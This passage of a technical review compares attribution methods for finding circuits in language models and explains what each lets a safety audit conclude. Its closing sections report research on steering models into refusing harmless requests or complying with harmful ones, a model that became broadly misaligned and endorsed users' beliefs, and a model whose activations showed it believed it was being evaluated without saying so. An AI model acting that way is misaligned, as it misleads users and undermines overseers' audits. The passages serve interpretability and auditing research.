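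Suppose three components have exact effects of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Estimates of 2, 1 and 0.2 are all wrong by 100%, but their order is right and their Pearson correlation with the exact effects is 1. Even exact scores can lead to an unfaithful circuit. For the OR function, the exact noising effects of x and y are both 0, so a circuit of top-ranked components may leave out both variables, and its faithfulness is then 0.

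### From exhaustive search to EAP-IG

ACDC, an early automated method, searches for a circuit by patching connections one at a time and dropping those that matter little. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that edge attribution patching (EAP) identified circuits better than ACDC and took much less time. They called this surprising, since EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had selected could improve the result.

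High overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee that the new circuit works. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks, using circuits built from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and exact patching of every connection. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on the greater-than task and at least 0.2 on naming the country for a capital. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block too low.

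Exact scores didn't always give the best circuit. On indirect object identification, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. But on a task about word categories ("diamonds, and other" followed by "gems"), EAP-IG with the Kullback-Leibler divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 connections, and neither version of exact patching did.

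Hanna and colleagues then looked for the source of EAP-IG's advantage by comparing its scores with the exact effects:

- EAP-IG's total error wasn't consistently lower than EAP's.
- Its Pearson correlation with the exact effects was higher on every task, and always above 0.8.
- Over all connections, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one.
- EAP-IG generally had more of the right connections only among the top 50 or so.

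EAP-IG therefore produced better circuits even though its estimates were not more accurate overall. Most of the 32,491 connections hardly matter, so the quality of a circuit depends on scoring a few of them accurately.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These comparisons used different tasks and circuit sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with fixed prompt pairs for four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

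- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and values above 1 mean that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that the circuits match the full model at every size.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to remove. The table compares this ensemble with the baselines on the three combinations where exact patching of every connection was practical. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

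| Scores from | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 2.43, 0.03 | 1.88, 0.02 | 1.19, 0.04 |

The two measures in a cell can't come from the same circuits. If the area under a curve is 2.30, the area between the curve and the line at 1 is at least 1.30, far more than 0.02. The same scores can produce both results if the experimenter selects connections differently. Hanna and colleagues note that choosing the highest signed scores gives a better-performing circuit, while choosing the largest absolute scores also keeps components that work against the right answer.

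Exact patching did well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it measures each connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing many at once. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured the probability that a connection in the circuit outranks one outside it. EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71, while exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 that random scores got.

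### Better circuits from less accurate scores

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran more of the methods on the benchmark, with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks as components. They also added a measure called compactness, the share of prompts on which a circuit prefers the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count more than they do in CPR. The figures below are averages over 12 combinations of model and task.

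| Scores from | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact denoising effect | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights held constant | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| RelP, gradients through attention | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Exact noising effect | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
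| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

A useless ranking still gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its curve rises to 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. Ranking components by their exact denoising effect scores barely higher, probably because it misses components that work only in combination.

A method can find more faithful circuits than another even when its estimates of individual effects are much less accurate. In Zhang and Wang's tests on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, GIM's estimates for single heads were much less accurate than those of attribution patching. On the same model and task, Arora and colleagues measured a CPR of 1.42 for GIM's circuits and 0.25 for those from attribution patching. Feed-forward blocks may account for much of the difference. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka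 attribution about these blocks but not about heads, and Nanda had already found that attribution patching estimates the first block badly. If a method ranks an essential block near the bottom, every small circuit built from that ranking leaves the block out and can perform badly, even if the estimates for all the heads are good.

The number of integration steps mattered more than the formula for weighting gradients. EAP-IG and conductance scored almost equally at five steps, although only conductance's formula satisfies completeness. Increasing the steps from five to ten raised the CPR of integrated gradients from 0.82 to 1.30, and thirty steps gave no further gain. For circuits made of connections, the same increase raised CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61.

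The results for RelP depend on the version and the type of component. The version with gradients through attention is closer to the one Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used in their experiments, but still scored below ten-step integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues credit RelP with finding influential neurons, which are smaller components than heads and blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also used RelP in EAP and EAP-IG on Llama 3.1, but compared only its best-performing variant with the published baselines, and this selection favours RelP.

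Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to avoid false negatives. Its average CPR was almost the same as that of the plain version of attribution patching (0.87) on the eight combinations where Arora and colleagues ran both. CPR rewards finding components with positive effects, but AtP* discards the sign, so this comparison doesn't test how well AtP* avoids false negatives. None of these comparisons include EAP-GP, so the gains that Zhang, Dong and colleagues report for it are hard to compare with the other figures.

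### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution treats the ranking as something to train. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step does the following:

1. Draw a random number k, and convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Components with higher scores get larger weights.
2. Run the model on the clean input, but replace each activation with a mixture of its own value and its corrupted value. The weight sets the share of its own value.
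3. Read the metric, and use a backward pass to adjust the scores so that the metric would rise.

Since k varies, the same scores must work for circuits of every size. Arora and colleagues proved that the first step of ordinary gradient descent produces, on average, a form of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps compute gradients while other components are partly corrupted in proportion to their scores, so the ranking can account for interactions.

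The version for connections leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It came first on every combination of model and task, by margins of 46% to 343%. The leaderboard uses prompts that entrants can't see, so memorised examples don't explain the result.

But those circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Their average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6, while a random ranking has a CMD of about 0.7. The training maximises the logit difference, so it favours circuits that corrupt whatever opposes the right answer. Selecting on absolute scores can bring EAP-IG's circuits closer to the model. This doesn't work for Matryoshka scores, which have no natural zero because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. To get a circuit that matches the model, a user would have to train with a different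 loss, which the method allows.

The results are also less one-sided on compactness. For circuits made of connections, EAP-IG averaged 0.93 on the validation prompts, while Matryoshka attribution averaged 0.83 in its standard version and 0.92 in a version trained more on small circuits.

### Sparse features

Marks and colleagues chose integrated gradients for learned features because attribution patching underestimated some of the effects. Arora and colleagues compared both methods on circuits of features in Llama 3.1 8B, using four subject-verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues and four arithmetic tasks. Integrated gradients had an average CPR of about 1.2 and attribution patching 1.1, so by this measure correcting the linear estimate with integration made little difference. A random ranking scored 0.26 and Matryoshka attribution 5.8.

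With neurons as the components, the two gradient methods again had almost the same CPR (about 1.5), but integrated gradients found better small circuits. Its compactness was 0.60, compared with 0.48 for attribution patching and 0.56 for standard Matryoshka attribution.

### Unstable scores and a failed approximation

An average over prompts can hide disagreement between them. Another team in the 2025 competition, led by Yaniv Nikankin, noticed that EAP-IG gave some connections positive scores on some prompts and negative scores on others from the same task. The team repeatedly resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose sign wasn't consistent across samples. It also changed how it selected connections, and the combined method had a higher CPR than EAP-IG on seven of the nine combinations the team entered. But its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 was worse, at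 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Méloux and colleagues separately found that EAP-IG's results were unstable across prompts and settings.

Scores also vary between training runs. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution with three random seeds. The average CPR over all 12 combinations had a standard deviation of only 0.04, but for Llama 3.1 on the harder science questions, the standard deviation was 0.43 around a mean of 2.50.

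The linear estimate can also fail for a whole model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared attribution patching with exact patching in two robot-control models. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, on the same household tasks and with the same kinds of changed instruction, their Pearson correlation was only 0.089, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.490). The rank correlation was also low, at 0.097, so the estimates couldn't even guide the choice of which layers to patch.

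Reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", caused some of the largest errors. In four layers of π0.5, the estimates for these changes were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects went down to about −0.35. Leaving out the directional changes raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097, so they don't account for the whole failure. The study suggests that nonlinear effects build up over the many layers after the patch, but it doesn't establish why this would affect one model so much more than the other.

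### Which method leads, and how far the results extend

| Target | Best-supported choice |
|---|---|
| Effect of one component | Exact patching |
| Fast estimates for many attention heads | Attribution patching, checked on a sample |
| Most important connections | EAP-IG, then exact patching of the top candidates |
| Circuit that favours the right answer most | Matryoshka attribution |
| Circuit that matches the full model | EAP-IG, or an ensemble that includes it |

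The result in the last row is the least settled. In the 2025 competition, different methods had the lowest CMD on different tasks, many entries were missing, and Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18 and EAP-IG had 0.22.

All the language models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters, and Mueller and colleagues included only combinations of model and task where the model was at least 75% accurate. The tasks also have a known right answer, a matched corrupted prompt and a metric that compares two tokens. The method rankings are good evidence for similar tasks in similar models, but much weaker evidence for behaviour that unfolds over a long answer or has no obvious corrupted prompt.

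Even within the benchmark, results depend on the choice of replacement. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. The test corrupts with matched prompts, so it favours scores computed in the same way. A circuit's faithfulness on one task is also weak evidence of its faithfulness on a related task. Hanna and colleagues found that their circuit for word categories had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming countries, but their circuit for naming countries had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on word categories.

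Accuracy is the easiest of the three targets to check in a new model, because the experimenter can patch a random sample of components and compare the results with the estimates. The sample has to include components with low scores, or it can't reveal false negatives. The contrast between GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 is a good reason to run this check before relying on the estimates, even when they have worked well in a similar model.

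## What each method lets a safety audit conclude

Benchmarks compare methods across many tasks, but a safety auditor has to decide what attribution scores show about one model. The auditor needs different evidence to claim that a component matters, that no other component does, or that removing certain parts would remove a dangerous behaviour.

### This component matters

Exact patching supports this claim directly because noising tests whether a component's clean activation was necessary on a given prompt, and denoising tests whether it was sufficient.

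A nonzero score from the other methods shows something weaker, even when the calculation is exact. A nonzero gradient score means a small enough change in the activation would alter the metric. A nonzero integrated gradients score means the metric responds to the component somewhere along the path. A nonzero Shapley value means switching the component changes the metric in at least one combination of clean and corrupted components. The effect of corrupting the component in an otherwise clean run could still be zero or have the opposite sign from the score. Measuring that effect takes one patched run per prompt, so an auditor has little reason to base a conclusion on an unchecked score.

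### The model does not rely on this feature

An auditor might want to show that a lending model ignores a protected characteristic. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores, but it also allows that score for features the model uses, so a zero score alone doesn't show that the model ignores the characteristic.

For example, let f(x, y) = x − 2xy, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 1). Switching x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when y is 0 and lowers it by 1 when y is 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both average these effects and give x a score of 0. But setting x to 0 at the actual values raises the output from −1 to 0. If x were a protected characteristic, its score would be 0 even though the model would treat applicants differently because of it, whether y is 0 or 1.

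The gradient with respect to x is −1 at (1, 1), so it would reveal the dependence here, but it would miss one hidden by saturation. A single exact patch can also miss a dependence if a backup component takes over. The impossibility theorems imply that auditors cannot infer local behaviour from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity without further assumptions about the model.

A better test is to vary the feature across the range of interest on many inputs, then repeat this while also changing features that might substitute for it. If the output never changes, the auditor has evidence that the feature doesn't affect the output under the changes tried, but not proof for every possible value.

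### Nothing else matters

An auditor who has patched the highest-ranked components still needs to know whether the ranking missed any. Kramár and colleagues devised a statistical bound on the missed effects:

1. Rank the components with AtP* and set aside the top K for exact patching. In their main test of the bound, K was 1,024.
2. Run subsampling, which corrupts each component with a small probability p in every run. In their experiments, p was 0.01 or 0.03.
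3. For each component outside the top K, let d be its subsampling score, the average effect of the subsets with it minus the average effect of those without it.
4. Test whether the component's true effect could be as large as some threshold θ.
5. Find the lowest θ that the test rules out for every component outside the top K.

Step 4 uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages when the groups have different sizes and spreads. Let s₊ be the standard deviation of the effects in the n₊ runs that corrupt the component, and s₋ the standard deviation in the n₋ runs that don't. The standard error of d is

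SE = √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

and the test statistic is (θ − |d|)/SE. A null hypothesis usually says that an effect is absent. Here it says that the component has an effect of at least θ, so rejecting it is evidence that the component is unimportant. The lowest θ the test can reject for one component is |d| + c × SE, where c depends on the confidence level, and the overall bound is the largest of these values.

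Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 runs with p = 0.03, so each component is corrupted in about 300 runs and clean in about 9,700. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the standard error is 0.0117. At 99% confidence, c is about 2.34, so c times the standard error adds 0.027 to the size of each difference.

| Component | Average effect with it | Average effect without it | d | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
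| A | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.470 | 0.500 | −0.030 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.032 |

If these were the only components left, the auditor could say with 99% confidence that none has an effect above 0.057. The test needs no correction for the number of components, because if any had an effect above the true limit, the procedure would have to clear that component wrongly, which happens at most 1% of the time.

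The same 10,000 runs provide an estimate for every component, but the bound becomes looser as the number of components grows. Among 100,000 components with no effect, the largest difference would typically be about 4.4 standard errors by chance alone. The bound would then be about 0.079, or half that with four times as many runs.

Kramár and colleagues calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. In one test, the bound detected the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where no large effect remained, the bound kept falling as they added runs. When they averaged over many prompt pairs, the bound took much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

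### When the bound can fail

The bound assumes that effects are nearly additive, because a component's pairwise interactions shift its subsampling score by p times their sum. Suppose a component has a true effect of 0.3 and an interaction of −0.008 with each of 1,000 others. With p = 0.03, the expected difference is 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, and the 99% bound would be about 0.087, far below the true effect. Lowering p to 0.01 raises the expected difference to 0.22 but corrupts each component in only a third as many runs.

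The t-test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold in their data. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the measured runs, may be more reliable but takes more compute. Skew is a particular concern when a component matters only on rare prompts. If a component has an effect of 10 on one prompt in 1,000 and none on the rest, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of including none of the prompts where it matters.

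Even a correct bound would not rule out this component, because its average effect is only 0.01. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour therefore needs prompts that trigger it. The bound covers only individual effects and can miss redundant components, so the auditor must also replace everything outside the proposed circuit at once.

### Proofs about a circuit

Replacing everything outside a circuit on a sample of inputs leaves open what happens on other inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a region. They combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network, then ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. They certify two properties:

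- **Input robustness:** the circuit stays within δ of the model for every input in the region, with the components outside the circuit fixed at chosen values such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** on each of a chosen set of inputs, the circuit stays within δ of the model when the components outside it take the activations they would have on any input in the region.

The tests used small networks that process images of digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and airport taxiways. Circuits that passed a check on sampled inputs were robust to small changes in the image only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. For patching robustness, circuits found with zero or mean replacement passed 33.3% to 63.3% of the time. The certified searches reached 100% with circuits of similar size, but took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for the others.

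Patching robustness covers replacing everything outside the circuit at once, so it doesn't imply that each part is unimportant alone. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that combines its components with exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two components copy the same input, so they cancel. Replacing both with their values from another input leaves the output unchanged, but replacing only one can flip it. The output can't flip this way if every mixture of activations from different inputs in the region could also arise from a single input in the region, but real networks need not meet that condition.

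Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models. An auditor can test a language model's circuit on many prompts and replacements, but can't yet obtain this kind of proof.

### The account covers the whole output

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, so their scores add up to the whole change in the metric between two runs, provided the set of components is suitable. Gradient scores and the effects of patching components separately are not guaranteed to add up to that change.

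The metric measures only part of the output, however. If the logits of "Mary" and "John" both fall by 5, their difference stays the same, but the model may now predict a different word. The scores also leave out whatever the two runs share, such as the language of the prompt.

To support a claim about the whole output, an auditor should replace everything outside the account and compare the full set of predictions, for instance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Hadad and colleagues' definitions can cover all the outputs, although their experiments used the logit difference.

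### Removing these parts will remove the behaviour

An audit can test the joint effect of a group of components directly by patching or ablating them together. The components' separate effects and Shapley values do not reliably predict this joint effect. Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the joint effect of all the scored components, but it does not guarantee this for a smaller group of them.

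Hadad and colleagues also look for blocking sets, which are sets of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. Removing a blocking set guarantees that the output differs from the original by more than δ for at least one input or replacement covered by the test. This doesn't show that the behaviour disappears, since the change might be small or occur on only one input. An auditor who wants to disable a behaviour should therefore have the altered model write full responses and check how often the behaviour still occurs.

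### The finding holds on new inputs

No attribution axiom implies that scores from one set of prompts will apply to another, and exact patching on the original prompts doesn't show that they will. The basic test is to repeat the interventions on prompts that weren't used in the search, including prompts of a different kind.

A related problem is that changing a few examples can change the circuit a method finds. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this with a method that works with any circuit-finding algorithm. It runs the algorithm 1,000 times, deleting each example with a fixed probability p_del in each run. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if the runs show with enough confidence that the algorithm includes that component more than a fraction τ of the time. It certifies exclusions in the same way and leaves undecided components out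 of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any set of examples within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The radius is

r = log(1.5 − τ)/log(p_del), rounded down

If someone replaces r examples, the random deletions remove all of them with probability p_del^r, and the algorithm then runs on the same data as before. The probability of including a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − p_del^r. If that probability started above τ, it stays above one half as long as p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ. For images, the default settings were τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, which give a radius of 1. Raising p_del to 0.99 gives a radius of 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the examples.

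This argument guarantees only a majority, which may not be enough for a second certification. With the default settings, one edit could lower a component's inclusion probability from just above 95% to just above 55%, and the method would then leave the component undecided. This guarantee is weaker than the claim by Anani and colleagues that the certified circuit remains unchanged.

In tests with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the greater-than task kept 1% of the connections and the ordinary circuit kept 4%, both with perfect accuracy. On new prompts for a harder version of indirect object identification, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with almost the same number of connections. These figures use the best circuit size for each method and the best certification settings for each task.

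The certificate covers which components the algorithm selects, not whether the circuit is faithful. On a set of difficult photographs, the full image model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. The high accuracy shows that the circuits favour the right class, but circuits that do so much better than the model don't reproduce its behaviour.

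| Guarantee | What it covers | Over which inputs | Certainty | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on missed effects | Average effect of each unmeasured component | The sampled prompt pairs | Chosen confidence level, if the assumptions hold | Language model with 12 billion parameters |
| Input robustness | Difference between circuit and model | Every input in a region, with fixed replacements | Proof | Small image networks |
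| Patching robustness | Difference between circuit and model | Chosen inputs, with replacements from every input in a region | Proof | Small image networks |
| Certified circuits | Stability of the decision to include a component | Every example set within r edits | 99.9% confidence | GPT-2 small and standard image models |

### Claims and the evidence for them

The table assumes exact calculations. "Gradient" means attribution patching, and "exact patching" means patching one component at a time.

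| Claim | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Exact patching | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This component matters | Suggests it | Suggests it | Show an effect in some combination | Shows it for the tested prompts | Patch on more prompts |
| Nothing else matters | No | No | No | No, because of redundancy | Bound missed effects, then replace everything else together |
| The model does not rely on this feature | No | No | No | Only for the change tested | Vary the feature and its possible substitutes |
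| The account covers the whole output | No | Total change in the metric only | Total change in the metric only | No | Replace everything else and compare all predictions |
| Removing these parts will remove the behaviour | No | No | No | Only for a single part | Remove the parts together and check full responses |
| The finding holds on new inputs | No | No | No | No | Repeat the interventions on new prompts |

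### Steering a model to refuse

Some safety research already combines attribution with these further tests. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied steering vectors that made models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The paper used EAP-IG to score the connections that carry the vectors' effect in three language models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

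They then kept the best-scoring connections in their steered state and set all the others to their unsteered state. Keeping between 8% and 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it, and random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. These tests support the chosen circuits as a whole, but they don't check each connection's score.

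Almost none of the highest-scoring connections led to attention queries or keys, but saturated attention could have given important connections low scores. Cheng and colleagues checked by freezing all the attention scores at their unsteered values, which lowered steering performance by only 8.83%. This is much better evidence than the low attribution scores that steering works mainly by other routes.

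The circuit tests fixed the earlier text of each response and measured only the positions where the steered and unsteered models predicted different next tokens, so they don't show that the circuit alone would produce a complete refusal. Because the scores and the tests used prompts from the same two datasets, the results also don't show that it would do so for new kinds of requests.

### Tracing misaligned responses

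*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes work at OpenAI that used attribution to investigate unwanted behaviour in two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns features from a model's activations, supplied about 2 million features to score.

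For each feature, they estimated how much replacing its strength with an average value would change the probability of a response. If g is the gradient of the loss, d the feature's direction, a the activation and ā the average activation, the estimate is

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

They calculated this for good and bad responses to the same prompt, then averaged the difference over prompts. The health study used 35 pairs of responses and the other study used 148.

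They then steered models with each of the 100 highest-ranked features, and GPT-5 graded the new responses. Many of these features increased or reduced the unwanted behaviour. Fewer did so among the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both studies. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

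These interventions are good evidence that the feature can influence both behaviours. They don't measure how accurate the attribution scores were, because steering raises or lowers a feature by a chosen amount, while the score estimates the effect of resetting it to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the estimate is poor where the gradient is on a plateau. Steering the top 100 features also couldn't reveal an important feature among the other 2 million, and the study gives no bound on what it missed.

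### How developers rate these tools

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Nanda and Kramár, moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted.

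Some safety audit tools don't use attribution scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

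A model owner who has a reason to mislead an auditor can do so with any of these tools, so outside auditors need enough access to run their own tests. The tools also need more testing. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.
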